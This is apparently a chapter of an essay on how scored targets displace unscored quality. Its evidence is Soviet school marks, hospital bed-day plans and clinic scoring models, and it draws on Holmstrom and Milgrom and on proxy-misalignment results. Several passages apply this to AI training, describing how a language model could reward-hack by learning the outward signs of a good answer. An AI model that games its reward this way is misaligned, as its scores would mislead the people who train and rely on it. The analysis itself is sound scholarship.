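The test closest to an audit measure of the kind machine-learning researchers can build into an experiment from the start took place after the Soviet Union had ended. In October 1992, 49 schools in two districts of St Petersburg (formerly Leningrad) gave all their tenth-graders a three-hour mathematics test on the nine-year course they had finished before the summer. Karp reports the design and results from a local publication of 1994.

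The first part had five groups of problems, on rewriting algebraic expressions, inequalities, systems of equations, functions and their graphs, and word problems. Each group had an easy problem worth up to 3 points, a harder one worth up to 6 and a very hard one worth up to 9. Pupils chose which problems to attempt, and only one from each group counted, so the maximum was 45.

In the group on functions, the easy problem was to draw the graph of y = x² − 6x + 5 and find the points where y is 5. Setting the expression equal to 5 gives x² − 6x = 0, so the points are at x = 0 and x = 6. The harder problem was to find the least value of x⁴ + 5x² + 2. Neither x⁴ nor 5x² can be negative, so the answer is 2, at x = 0. The easy problems matched the standard requirements of ordinary schools, and the harder ones matched those of schools with an advanced mathematics course.

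The pupils received no mark for the test, but 15 points, or all five easy problems done perfectly, corresponded to a 5 at an ordinary school. Nine points, or three easy problems, corresponded to a 3.

The second part had twelve questions, worth up to 3 points each, that needed less technique and more thought. One asked for an equation with exactly four roots between −3 and 5. A pupil who understands what a root is can write x(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) = 0 in a few seconds, but one who has only practised solving equations may not know where to begin.

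Teachers had little reason to inflate the results. The organisers planned to judge them only by the change between this test and a second one, which was never held. The classes were also new, so a poor score reflected on the pupils' previous teachers. Karp accepts that some pupils must have copied but thinks cheating was limited.

Of the 2,175 pupils who took the test, 952, or almost 44%, failed it by scoring fewer than nine points on the first part. None of them had been failing mathematics by their school marks. They had all entered the tenth year on their ninth-year marks, which were usually quite good and certainly no lower than 3. In some classes nobody reached nine points. Another 572 pupils, or 26%, scored at least 15, the equivalent of a 5. Seventy-five pupils scored 30 or more, and 65 of them went to the same school.

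| Type of school | Pupils | Average on first part (out of 45) | Average on second part (out of 36) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General education | 838 | 6.80 | 11.44 |
| Humanities | 634 | 9.54 | 13.73 |
| Physics and mathematics | 475 | 18.45 | 24.56 |
| All pupils tested | 2,175 | 10.70 | 15.62 |

The last row includes 228 pupils from outside the three types listed. The average score at the general education schools was a failing one. The specialised schools attracted many of the stronger pupils, so these results don't show that the general schools taught worse. Humanities schools as a group still did better at mathematics than the general schools, although some had promised not to burden children with it.

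The second part of the test revealed a weakness that would not have shown in the pass rate even if teachers had marked honestly. Karp writes that it was by no means rare for pupils to handle calculations and standard procedures fairly well but be unable to manage the simplest reasoning. A teacher could have given these pupils a 3 or a 4 in good faith for the exercises they had practised.

Girls made up 577 of the 952 pupils who scored below nine points but only 265 of the 572 who scored fifteen or more, so their larger number at the bottom is not explained just by more girls taking the test. Teachers had traditionally thought of "slackers" as boys, since girls followed the school's requirements more closely. Karp suggests that attitudes had changed and people no longer considered mathematics necessary for girls. It is also possible that teachers had long given girls credit for diligence and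 overlooked what the girls did not understand. Karp knows of no earlier Soviet figures that could settle the question.

The 44% figure could be too low because pupils had no mark to work for, and some may not have tried. They may also have forgotten material over the summer. Teachers who knew about the second test had a mild reason to prefer a low first score, because it would leave more room for improvement. The figure could also be too high, because one of the two districts contained one of the city's best mathematics schools, which drew children from everywhere and raised the average. The other eighteen districts did not take part, and Karp expects that results elsewhere, especially in smaller cities, would have been somewhat lower. Pupils who had left school after the ninth year did not sit the test.

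The timing is a bigger problem for using the test as evidence about Soviet schools. These pupils had done most of their schooling under the Soviet system but received their ninth-year marks in 1992, months after it collapsed. By then teachers' real pay had fallen to a fraction of what it had been and often came late. Supervision had weakened, schools were competing for good pupils, and many teachers had neither the time nor the wish to spend hours with weak ones. Karp says it was simpler to give such a pupil a 3. That 3 would look the same in the register as one a teacher had given in 1982 to protect the school's pass rate.

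Nobody had given these schools a comparable test in the 1980s, so the results cannot show how much of the gap was new. The inspectors' tests in Vinnytsia, from before the collapse, show a gap in the same direction, with about 20% of pupils failing. But those pupils were in another republic and took different tests, so the difference between 20% and 44% does not measure how much standards or marking declined between the two periods.

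## Beds, visits and point scores in Soviet medicine

A teacher who changed a 2 to a 3 falsified the register, but a hospital could usually improve its figures without falsifying anything, because most of the figures recorded what it had or how busy it was. If the staff pushed another bed into a full ward, for example, the hospital could accurately report one more bed.

### What the planners counted

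*Planning the Development of Public Health* (Sadomskiy, 1960) is a manual published in Moscow in 1959 and translated for an American government agency the next year. It names four basic indices for the health plan: hospital beds and places in nurseries, sanatoria and rest homes. Planners also estimated the number of doctors' posts. Budgets and staffing followed from these figures, none of which measured whether patients got better.

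Sadomskiy used bed counts to judge quality as well. He considered the growing number of specialised beds, such as surgical and tuberculosis beds, a very characteristic sign that hospital care was improving. This is partly reasonable, since a tuberculosis patient is better off in a tuberculosis ward, but the number of beds doesn't show whether the ward has the right drugs.

Planners calculated how many beds a town needed from the number of bed-days its patients would use, a bed-day being one patient in one bed for one day. Sadomskiy's example assumes that 18% of 1,000 inhabitants need a hospital in a given year, that each stays 19 days, and that each bed is in use for 340 days, the ministry's norm for cities:

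- 1,000 × 0.18 = 180 patients
- 180 × 19 = 3,420 bed-days
- 3,420 ÷ 340 = 10.06 beds

If doctors could send the same 180 patients home after 13 days, the town would need only 6.9 beds. Treating people faster would therefore weaken the town's claim to beds, and to the money and staff that came with them. Sadomskiy wanted shorter stays and suggested achieving them through quicker diagnosis and better drugs. But he also took an under-used bed as a sign that an area had too many beds or organised them badly, so a hospital that emptied its beds sooner had to find more patients or explain why the beds were empty.

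### Twice as many beds

The official figures grew substantially over the next three decades. The table draws on two histories of the period. *Состояние и возможности советского здравоохранения в 1960—1980-х годах* (Затравкин, Вишленкова and Чалова, 2021) takes its statistics from official handbooks. *The Influence of Initial Conditions on the Features and Problems* (Davis, 2001), an economist's study of Soviet and Russian health care, compiles a similar series.

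| Quantity | Earlier | Later | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 432,000 (1960) | 1,256,000 (1989) | Затравкин and colleagues |
| Hospital beds | 1.74 million (1960) | 3.76 million (1989) | Затравкин and colleagues |
| Hospital admissions per 100 people | 20.6 (1965) | 25.1 (1985) | Davis |
| Visits to doctors per person per year | 6.8 (1965) | 11.4 (1985) | Davis |
| People given a one-off check-up | 107 million (1975) | 125 million (1988) | Затравкин and colleagues |

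Zatravkin and colleagues accept the bed figures as real but examine where the beds went. Of the beds added in 1960, only 32% were in buildings designed as hospitals. Another 44% were in buildings adapted from other uses, and 22% were added to existing hospitals, which made their wards fuller. By 1975, construction had partly caught up, and 63% of new beds were in purpose-built hospitals.

Over the same three decades, the average floor space per patient fell from 3.5 to 2 square metres. *The Health Crisis in the USSR* (Feshbach, 1990) gives a higher average of 4.2 square metres and reports 2 only for places like Georgia. The two sources may have measured space differently, but both figures are far below the official norm of 7. In 1988, 61% of wards held six to ten patients, and wards for twenty or more outnumbered those for one or two. Crowding made it harder to keep wards clean and helped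 infections spread.

The bed count also did not measure the quality of hospital facilities. In a 1988 survey, 15% of hospitals had no running water, 24% had no sewerage and almost half had no hot water. Feshbach reports that the Soviet Union spent 15,000 to 18,000 roubles to build and equip each hospital bed, while Czechoslovakia spent 80,000. An official who had to deliver a certain number of beds could therefore provide four or five for the price of one Czechoslovak bed, and all of them would count toward the plan.

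The new beds were less useful than the total suggested, but some were badly needed. In 1957 the country had 70 beds for every 10,000 people, and Sadomskiy put the minimum need at 100. For someone with pneumonia, a bed in a converted office might be much better than no bed.

The number of doctors had a similar weakness as a measure. Speakers at a national congress of doctors in 1988 complained that medical schools had lowered their standards for applicants, graduates and teachers because they had to turn out more graduates. They also complained that students spent too much time working on farms and building sites. One professor compared young doctors to untrained recruits and said they were afraid of every patient. Feshbach reports that the health minister, Yevgeny Chazov, said 40% of new graduates could not read a cardiogram. Doctors also had more to do because the number of nurses per doctor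 fell from 3 in 1975 to 2.7 in the second half of the 1980s, against a norm of 3.5.

### Keeping the beds full

Hospitals also had a plan for bed-days. A hospital with 100 beds and a norm of 340 days per bed had to record 34,000 bed-days a year. It could do this with 2,000 patients staying 17 days each, or 3,400 staying 10 days each. A patient who was nearly well took little work, whereas a new one had to be examined, diagnosed and perhaps operated on, so it was easier to meet the plan by keeping the first patient another week.

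Feshbach says that hospitals tended to keep patients for three weeks, whether they had come for an appendectomy or for heart treatment. He attributes this partly to medical custom and partly to the bed-day plan, a standard measure of a hospital's success. The extra days could do harm, because infections were common on the wards. But his account is part of a short survey of the whole health system, and he gives no ward records or testimony from doctors to support it.

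The national figures are at least consistent with his explanation. Затравкин and colleagues report that the average stay rose from 13.5 to 16 days between the 1960s and the 1980s, almost three times the American figure. Davis's slightly different figures, 14.9 days in 1965 and 16.7 in 1985, allow a rough check. In 1965, there were 206 admissions and 9.6 beds per 1,000 people. At 14.9 days per admission, that came to about 3,070 bed-days, or 320 days per bed. In 1985, there were 251 admissions and 13 beds per 1,000 people. At 16.7 days per admission, that came to about 4,190 bed-days, or 322 days per bed. The number of beds had grown faster than admissions, and longer stays made up the difference almost exactly. If stays had remained at 14.9 days, each bed would have been in use for only 288 days.

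Stays may instead have lengthened first, for medical reasons such as an ageing population with more chronic disease. The beds may then have followed, because longer stays justified more beds under the planners' formula. The figures cannot show which came first.

Hospitals also had reasons unrelated to the plan for keeping patients. Feshbach notes that primary care was so poor that people went into hospital for diagnosis. Eurohealth's *Implementing Hospital Reform in Central and Eastern Europe and Central Asia* (2001) describes the same long stays ten years after the Soviet Union ended, and attributes them to a lack of money and technology, outdated treatment rules, perverse financial incentives and a shortage of care outside hospitals. Many hospitals also provided social care, and an old woman with no heating at home could have good reason to stay longer.

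Officials could have discouraged unnecessary stays by also scoring length of stay. *On the economic assessment of hospitals* (Nizamov, 1978) describes a method that compares a hospital's average bed occupancy and length of stay with Union averages for similar hospitals. This could identify a hospital that kept patients much longer than others did. But if nearly all hospitals kept patients too long, the average would also be too long.

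### Visits and check-ups

A polyclinic, the standard Soviet outpatient clinic, had a plan for visits and reported the visits it received as a percentage of the visits planned. Калинина, Плахотя and Щавелева (2003) still include this percentage among the indicators in a Minsk manual on analysing a polyclinic's work. They warn that it can rise because more people are ill, the population is older or the clinic is doing more preventive work, so a manager should find out why it has changed.

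The manual refers to a Soviet health ministry letter of May 1988 for the rules on what counts as a visit. Visits "for illness" include coming to collect a certificate, an extract from one's records, a referral to a sanatorium or a death certificate, so a clinic could record a visit for illness after the patient had died. Visits to collect death certificates cannot have been common enough to affect the national total much. A clinic could raise its count more by asking patients to come back for a signature or a test result, and every such visit would have been genuine.

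By 1985 the average person was visiting a doctor more than eleven times a year, but Затравкин and colleagues report that over a quarter of the population went for years without seeing one. Soviet studies that Davis cites estimated that doctors never learned of a third of illnesses in cities and two-thirds in the countryside. The average number of visits could keep rising even if the people going without care never saw a doctor.

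Check-ups were supposed to find such people. In 1988, 125 million people, a little over 40% of the population, had a one-off preventive examination. Yet 28% of patients whose cancer was newly detected in 1987 were already at stage III, and another 21% were at stage IV, when Soviet doctors could do little for them. Chazov said that prevention had become "overgrown with empty declarations, general slogans and pious wishes".

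Doctors found half of all cancers late despite the high count of check-ups, but this does not prove that the check-ups were perfunctory. The figures cover a single year, so they cannot show whether detection got better or worse as check-ups increased. Even conscientious doctors might have missed many tumours for lack of equipment, since only 2% of polyclinics could offer an ultrasound scan and only 5% an endoscopy.

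A large study of the population's health around the 1970 census gives better evidence of what clinics missed. Doctors examined people in the countryside and compared their findings with the local clinics' records. The clinics had failed to recognise about a quarter of chronic illnesses in men and a third in women. Once the researchers added these cases, the age group with the most illness shifted from people in their forties to those aged 70 and over, so the clinics' records had made old people look healthier than they were. This is close to an audit measure, because the researchers looked for illness themselves instead of relying on the clinics to report it. The study covered all the Soviet republics, but it was a single survey, so it cannot show whether the records became less accurate as the number of visits grew.

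### The death rate of 1935

Adding beds to a crowded ward and counting a collected certificate as a visit are ways of gaming a measure, but the reported beds and visits exist. Soviet officials also published false figures, and the clearest medical case is the death rate in the 1930s.

The statistical yearbook of 1935 gave the death rate as 16 per 1,000 people. Zatravkin and Vishlenkova (2019), in *Early Soviet Medicine*, compare this with a reconstruction that demographers made from archival records and published in 1993, which puts the 1935 rate at 20.6. If the reconstruction is right, the published rate left out more than a fifth of the deaths. Similarly, Stalin told a party congress in 1930 that the rate had fallen to 19, while the reconstruction puts it at 27.

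The lower figures made the Soviet Union compare better with other countries. A Soviet reference work of 1935 gave death rates for 1931 of 11.2 in Germany, 12.5 in England and 16.3 in France. The lower Soviet figure of 16 made the country appear to have caught up with France, but the higher figure of 20.6 was almost twice Germany's rate.

Honest error could explain some of the gap. Hospitals sent in their returns late or not at all, and in 1933 the government made it a crime for medical staff to miss reporting deadlines. The rules for calculating the figures also changed several times. But Zatravkin and Vishlenkova conclude that staff at Gosplan, the state planning agency, processed the data to give an illusion of well-being, and that officials in the Russian republic's health commissariat knew the true rate was much higher than party leaders said. Part of their evidence comes from the interrogation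 records of Gosplan statisticians whom the police had arrested for supposedly undermining confidence in the figures. Statements made under Stalinist interrogation deserve little trust, but the gap between the yearbook and the archives does not depend on them.

In this case, the central statisticians falsified the totals. The returns they received from doctors and registrars were accurate enough for demographers to reconstruct the death rate sixty years later, so the leaders of the 1930s could still find out how many people were dying, even though the public could not. Under percentomania, teachers gave false marks, so the ministry no longer knew what pupils had learned.

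Officials published an unfavorable figure when it suited them. Sadomskiy's manual gives infant mortality in 1940 as 184 deaths per 1,000 births, the same number as the archival reconstruction. By 1959 the government could admit the 1940 figure because it made the latest rate, 45 per 1,000, look like a great success.

### Targets, money and what the ministry knew

After Gorbachev made him health minister in 1987, Chazov complained that the health service had adopted the economy's bureaucratic habits, chasing quantitative indices and achievements and neglecting quality. Feshbach makes a similar criticism of earlier leaders. In his account, they saw mortality falling under Khrushchev, looked only at what was going into the health service, ignored the figures on illness, and concluded that they could safely move resources elsewhere.

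Zatravkin and colleagues disagree that anyone was misled, arguing that the ministry and the government had complete information. Two health ministers before Chazov cited the ministry's own statistics in memoranda to the party's Central Committee and asked for emergency measures, and thousands of doctors wrote in to describe a catastrophe. The leadership told them to be patient. It issued resolutions on improving health care in 1968, 1977 and 1982, but Chazov considered them too vague to have any effect. Health care's share of the state budget fell from 6.6% in 1960 to 4.6% in 1985. The historians argue that there was money for space and weapons, and that early deaths caused the leaders no political trouble because enough children were being born to replace the people who died.

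This is a serious alternative to the view that targets caused the poor care. If leaders knew that care was bad and chose not to pay for better, more accurate measures would have changed nothing. Low pay could also explain much of the careless work. Doctors earned the same salary however many patients they saw, and by Davis's figures, medical wages fell from 82% of the national average in 1965 to 70% in 1985.

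But lack of money does not explain everything. Затравкин and colleagues say that funding barely kept up with population growth, whereas Davis estimates that real spending on health rose by 92% between 1970 and 1985, while the population grew by 14%. Davis's estimate may be too high, because real spending is hard to measure in an economy with fixed prices and constant shortages. Even so, the Soviet Union paid for twice as many beds and almost three times as many doctors. If lack of money had been the only problem, the ministry might have opened fewer hospitals and supplied them with hot water.

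The planners' targets help to explain why the money went on beds and doctors, but disposable syringes also had a target, and industry could not make enough to meet it. Feshbach reports that in 1987 the country needed 3.5 billion syringes, the plan called for 100 million, and factories made 7.8 million. An official under pressure could always add another bed, because it needed only a frame, a mattress and some floor space.

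A remark by Затравкин and colleagues about the leaders' motives links the two explanations. They write that officials were concerned only that medical care should be visibly accessible. Free and accessible care was the proudest claim of Soviet medicine, so officials funded access and considered their constitutional duty done when the access figures were high. On this account, the figures did not deceive the leaders but gave them a respectable reason not to act on what they knew. Officials blamed the poor results on careless doctors and, from the 1980s, on patients who had neglected their health.

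Life expectancy is a poor check on these measures because it depends on too many things besides the quality of hospitals. It fell from 70.4 years in 1965 to 67.7 in 1980, while the number of beds per person rose by 30%, but adults were also drinking almost 40% more alcohol, by Davis's figures. When Gorbachev's government campaigned against drinking, life expectancy recovered to 69.8 years in 1987, although the hospitals were still crowded.

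### The model of end results

If counting beds and visits was the problem, the natural remedy was to score results instead. The "model of end results" does this for a doctor, a department, a clinic or a whole region. *Методика комплексной оценки деятельности медицинской организации*, a post-Soviet teaching handout from the medical university in Ivanovo, explains the method step by step.

Experts choose a few performance indicators and set a norm for each. A clinic that exactly meets a norm earns a fixed number of points, between three and six. It gains or loses points for each unit by which it does better or worse. The experts also choose some defects, such as justified complaints, which have no norm and only cost points. The final score is

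(performance points − defect points) ÷ points for meeting every norm.

The handout works through a city polyclinic:

| Performance indicator | Norm | Points at norm | Points per unit | Achieved | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days of sick leave per 100 workers | 900 | 5 | −0.02 | 1,050 | 2 |
| New disability cases per 1,000 workers | 35 | 3 | −0.2 | 40 | 2 |
| Disabled people rehabilitated (%) | 15 | 3 | +1.0 | 17 | 5 |
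| Population in the healthiest group (%) | 20 | 4 | +0.2 | 25 | 5 |
| Total | | 15 | | | 14 |

For example, the clinic's patients took 150 more days of sick leave than the norm. At 0.02 points a day, the clinic loses 3 points, so its score falls from 5 to 2.

The clinic also loses points for two defects. Its diagnosis differed from the hospital's in 2.5% of cases, which takes off 1.25 points at 0.5 points per percentage point. Three justified complaints per 1,000 people take off another 0.9. The result is (14.0 − 2.15) ÷ 15 = 0.79, which the handout prints as 0.78. Scores from 0.71 to 0.80 put a clinic in category III of five, and a score of 0.91 or more puts it in category I.

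This is better than counting beds because the clinic earns nothing for an extra visit or another doctor, and it loses points when its patients become disabled. However, the clinic's own doctors decide who belongs in the healthiest group. In a hypothetical example that is not in the handout, they move another 10% of the population into that group without treating anyone. The group's share rises from 25% to 35%, and that indicator earns 7 points instead of 5. The score becomes (16.0 − 2.15) ÷ 15 = 0.92, which moves the clinic from category III to category I.

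To gain the same two points honestly, the clinic would have to cut sick leave by 100 days per 100 workers or prevent 10 new disability cases per 1,000. Either could take years. Eliminating every justified complaint would gain only 0.9 points.

Calling sick people healthy is falsification, but the sick-leave indicator also allows formalism. A doctor who refuses a sick note to a worker with a fever reduces the number of days taken, and the figure is accurate, but the worker is still just as ill and is now at the factory.

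The handout also requires each norm to be at least 5% better than the best result so far, and experts must revise it once someone reaches it. This is meant to keep everyone improving. But if the experts accept the relabelled 35% as the region's best result, the new norm will be at least 36.75%. A neighbouring clinic with honest doctors and the same figures as the original example would then earn only 1.65 points for its 25%. Its total score would fall from 0.79 to 0.57, moving it from category III to category V with no change in its work. The rule also gives a clinic a reason not to do too well in any one year, much as Soviet brigades held back their output for fear that the state would cut their pay rates.

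The model supplies only one of the four numbers that the handout averages into a clinic's overall score. Another comes from experts who read patients' records and compare the treatment with a written standard, much as a rubric reward checks an answer against a list. In the handout's example, a man of 32 with pneumonia goes home with a normal temperature but still has crackling in his lung. The experts give 50% on each of four items: the choice of treatment, tests (there was no X-ray at discharge), therapy (there was no physiotherapy) and the result. The average is 0.5, and the missing physiotherapy lowers it as much as the crackling does. With the X-ray and the physiotherapy, the case could have scored 0.75 even if his lung had sounded the same.

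The staffing score has a similar problem. A doctor with the first-class qualification and 11 years of experience scores 0.8, while a beginner with no qualification grade and two years of experience scores 0.25. But each new method a doctor introduces adds 0.1, so six new methods would put the beginner ahead.

It is uncertain how much of this is Soviet. The handout does not date the method, and its references to licensing and accreditation belong to the 1990s or later. Калинина and colleagues also recommend the model for assessing polyclinics in Belarus, and its use in two former Soviet republics suggests a common origin before 1991. Davis mentions late attempts to base health planning on outputs, which worked locally but failed when the government tried to extend them. The model would fit among these attempts, but that is an inference from its content. The calculations above show what the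 formula would reward, but the handout does not report any clinic gaming its score.

### Checking the diagnosis after death

One defect on the handout's list for hospitals, a mismatch between the doctors' diagnosis and the autopsy, looks much harder to game. A pathologist can examine the body after a patient dies, and the doctors can no longer change what the pathologist will find. This checks whether the doctors understood the illness far better than counting beds does, and it would make a good audit measure if nothing depended on the result.

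The handout lists a high rate of disagreement between doctors' diagnoses and the pathologist's findings as a defect, and defects lower the score. The pathologist can keep the rate down by deciding that a doubtful case agrees with the diagnosis, which is easier if the pathologist and the doctors report to the same hospital head. Doctors can write a diagnosis broad enough to cover several findings. The hospital can also avoid examining the bodies most likely to reveal a wrong diagnosis.

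Neither the handout nor Затравкин and colleagues provide evidence that Soviet hospitals did any of this. The historians do report many diagnostic errors, and they describe a 1990 expert review that found 51.7% of maternal deaths had been preventable. Outside experts could therefore still find serious failures, so the hospitals had not hidden everything, but the review does not show whether the hospitals had been reporting those failures themselves.

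The equivalent check on polyclinics compared their diagnosis with the hospital's. From 1947 the ministry merged hospitals with polyclinics so that the same doctor could follow a patient through both. Sadomskiy expected this to improve care, and it may have done, since the doctor on the ward already knew the patient. But it also weakened the check, because the second diagnosis might come from a close colleague of the first doctor, or from the same doctor.

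An inspector could guard against selective autopsies by asking how many of the dead the hospital had autopsied. Suppose 100 patients die and autopsies on all of them would reveal 20 wrong diagnoses. If the hospital autopsies only the 60 most straightforward cases and finds 3 errors, it can truthfully report a disagreement rate of 5%. The other 17 errors are among the 40 patients it did not autopsy.

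## Why scored criteria displace unscored quality

One short argument can account for both the inflated marks in Soviet schools and the long stays in Soviet hospitals. It has four premises:

- Good work has several parts. A good mathematics teacher gets pupils to calculate correctly and also to reason.
- The score covers only some of those parts.
- Whoever does the work has limited time and attention.
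- Rewards depend on the score.

If all four are true, people will move effort from the unscored parts to the scored ones, and the score can rise while the work gets worse. This can happen without any dishonesty. A teacher who cares about her pupils may still spend class time on routine exercises if the head will check the pass rate but not whether the class can reason.

Any of the premises can fail. The parts of good work sometimes improve together, so a hospital that had to reduce infections might reduce crowding in its wards, which would also make patients more comfortable. A worker may have time to spare. Some people ignore the rewards, like the nurses in Sochi who studied to become better at their work. A language model doesn't get tired, so the third premise doesn't apply to it as stated. But an answer has limited room, and each round of training moves the policy towards whatever raised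 its score, whether or not anything else improved.

### A teacher with two tasks

Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) turned this argument into a mathematical model. It begins with an American dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to teach only the basic skills in the tests, and to stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking or giving pupils practice in speaking and writing. In 1989 a South Carolina teacher went further and gave her geography classes answers to the state tests to improve her own rating.

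In the model, a teacher chooses how much effort to put into basic skills (task 1) and higher-order thinking (task 2). The employer can measure only the first, and pays a fixed wage plus a bonus for each unit of measured performance. If the teacher does some of both tasks, the best bonus is

(B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) ÷ (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are what a little more effort on each task is worth to the employer. The C terms describe how the teacher's personal cost of effort rises, and C₁₂/C₂₂ is how much effort on task 2 the teacher gives up for each extra unit of effort on task 1. In the denominator, r is the teacher's dislike of risk and σ² is the amount of chance in the measurement. Both make the best bonus smaller, because the employer has to pay a teacher who dislikes risk more to accept an uncertain income.

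Suppose the measurement is perfect, so the denominator is 1, and each extra hour on basic skills displaces half an hour of discussion. If an hour of either is worth 1, the best bonus is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If an hour of discussion is worth 2, the best bonus is zero. If it is worth 3, the best bonus is −0.5, and the employer should penalise good test results. A better test of basic skills would not help in any of these cases, because the test is already accurate. If the two tasks make each other easier, C₁₂ is negative, which raises the best bonus.

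Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider a starker case, in which effort moves freely between the tasks and the unmeasurable task is essential. In their example, a homeowner could easily put a bonus for finishing on time in a builder's contract but has no way to measure courtesy or attention to detail. The table applies the same reasoning to a teacher, with invented numbers. She willingly prepares lessons for 10 hours a week, and the burden of working longer is half the square of the extra hours. The value of her teaching is the hours on one task multiplied by the hours on the other.

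| Pay | Hours on basic skills | Hours on discussion | Value | Teacher's cost | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 5 | 5 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Bonus of 2 per hour on basic skills | 12 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Bonus of 10 per hour on both, if the employer could measure both | 10 | 10 | 100 | 50 | 50 |

With the bonus of 2, she works 12 hours, the point at which the burden of another hour would equal the bonus. She spends them all on basic skills because discussion earns nothing extra. A bonus of 0.1 would also end the discussions, so the best available contract has no bonus. It yields half of what the employer could get by measuring both tasks.

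This result depends on the 10 hours she gives willingly. If she did nothing without a bonus, a fixed wage would produce no teaching. The result is also extreme because she doesn't care how she divides her time, whereas most teachers would still spend some of it on discussion. In the first example, where a bonus displaces only part of the unmeasured work, a small bonus can still be worthwhile.

Employers seem to avoid bonuses where measurement is poor. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research on American electronics firms, which could sell through their own employees or through independent agents on commission. The best predictor of whether a firm used its own employees was how hard it was to measure what each person had sold. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving measurable tasks to one worker for a bonus and the rest to another for a fixed wage.

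Soviet teachers already had something close to a fixed wage, yet school heads still pressed them to change marks. An official who follows Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice therefore has to weaken every consequence of the score, including the head's displeasure as well as pay. Dairi's proposed bonuses would have been safe only if the new inspectors could measure nearly everything that mattered.

### When a score leaves something out

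*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines how bad the outcome can get when a machine pursues an incomplete goal without stopping. In the paper's model, a person cares about several attributes of the world but can include only some of them in the proxy. A robot then keeps changing the world to raise the proxy's value, without taking the other attributes into account.

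Their example is a content recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true value is the sum of the four. Because attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four numbers can total at most 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy because those are the easiest to measure. The starting values below are invented, and the last row shows the proxy at its maximum.

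| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the robot helps, because the system had too little revenue and engagement. After the middle row, it keeps raising the proxy by reducing diversity and well-being, and the designers end up worse off than when they started. If they watched only the proxy, they would see steady progress throughout.

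In this example the loss stops at 14.1 because the robot gains nothing by pushing an attribute below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that in other cases the true value can fall below any level one cares to name, whichever attributes the proxy includes and whatever method the robot uses. The proof needs several assumptions:

- Resources are limited, so past some point the robot can improve one attribute only by reducing another.
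- The person values every attribute, and no amount of one makes up for an unlimited loss of another.
- At least one unscored attribute can fall far enough to do serious damage.
- The proxy never changes, and the robot pursues it to the limit.

Soviet institutions satisfied the first two assumptions fairly well but not the last. No hospital director raised bed-days as far as possible, because directors got tired, worried about scandals and often cared about patients. Soviet schools still taught a good deal of mathematics. A training procedure has none of these restraints, although developers can stop it.

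Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that this problem can be avoided in two ways. If the robot can hold every unscored attribute constant, any rise in a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain. Alternatively, the person can keep replacing the proxy with one based on the attributes that matter most at the moment. This guarantees improvement for a while if the robot wastes nothing and changes things slowly relative to how often the person checks. But the person has to know how the unscored attributes are doing, and Soviet education officials lacked that information about calculus.

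A proxy can also mislead by rewarding something that is only a means to the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which even a small reward of this kind misleads the agent. Suppose reaching the goal earns 100 points, and each step spent at an intermediate stage earns 5. After reaching the goal, the agent has to spend a long time in a state that earns nothing. If that takes 50 steps, going for the goal earns about 2 points a step, so the agent does better by staying at the intermediate stage forever. Soviet bed-day plans likewise rewarded a means to recovery.

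The teacher and the robot in these examples both do the scored work, so the pupils learn their basic skills and the revenue is real. The models therefore explain neglect better than they explain formalism, where even the scored work may lack substance. Holmstrom and Milgrom allow for this in a more general version, in which the worker can also raise the measure through activities the employer doesn't want, such as manipulating the accounts. If such an activity takes less effort than the real work, the reward will encourage it.

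### Conformity without a planner

The sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, explain hollow compliance without relying on scores. They wrote largely about the United States, which had no central plan for its schools and hospitals. They argue that organisations adopt certain departments, procedures and qualifications because society expects a proper organisation to have them. Conforming earns legitimacy, meaning that governments, courts and the public accept the organisation as sound. Legitimacy brings money and makes the organisation likely to survive, whether or not the procedures work.

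Meyer and Rowan place organisations on a scale by how easily customers can judge their output. Those with easily judged output survive mainly by being efficient. Schools, research units and government offices are at the other end of the scale. They need people's confidence, which close inspection could destroy by exposing the difference between official procedure and daily work. So they loosen the connection between the two, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. These organisations set vague goals, leave professionals alone and turn inspection into a ceremony. They also play down data on results, so that "schools produce students, not learning" and hospitals treat patients without much attention to cure rates.

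This fits parts of the Soviet record that the incentive models leave out. An inspector found that managers at one Ukrainian school had made the same recommendations after every lesson, which suggests that their inspections of lessons were ceremonial. Fedir Haienko claimed that contests ended in formality because they were imposed from above, but American schools developed their own ceremonies without that pressure.

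Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts that effort would return to the neglected work if officials stopped rewarding a score, while Meyer and Rowan's predicts that much of the ceremony would remain, because a school would still have to look like a school. Meyer and Rowan also expect organisations to avoid measuring results. Soviet officials, by contrast, collected figures constantly, though few of these concerned what patients or pupils had gained.

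Meyer and Rowan do not regard decoupling as fraud. Staff who keep up official appearances often also work hard to make things run, much as the teachers with their "sedentary complexes" did, and the arrangement may serve the organisation well in the long run. Their article offers a theory and suggests research, but it does not measure how often any of this happens.

A language model does not need legitimacy, but the people who compare its answers have ideas about what a competent answer looks like, and the reward model is trained on their choices. The policy could therefore learn to produce the outward signs of a careful answer, and this would have little to do with a criterion missing from the list of what is scored.

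### Soviet factories as a control case

Soviet factories gamed their targets even though they produced things that officials could count and weigh, so the difficulty of measuring quality cannot be the only cause of gaming. The economist Joseph Berliner studied factory managers of the 1930s and 1940s for his 1957 book *Factory and Manager in the USSR*, partly by interviewing people who had left the country. The managers hoarded labour, materials and spare capacity, rushed to meet quotas at the end of each plan period, and preferred products that were easy to make to those their customers needed.

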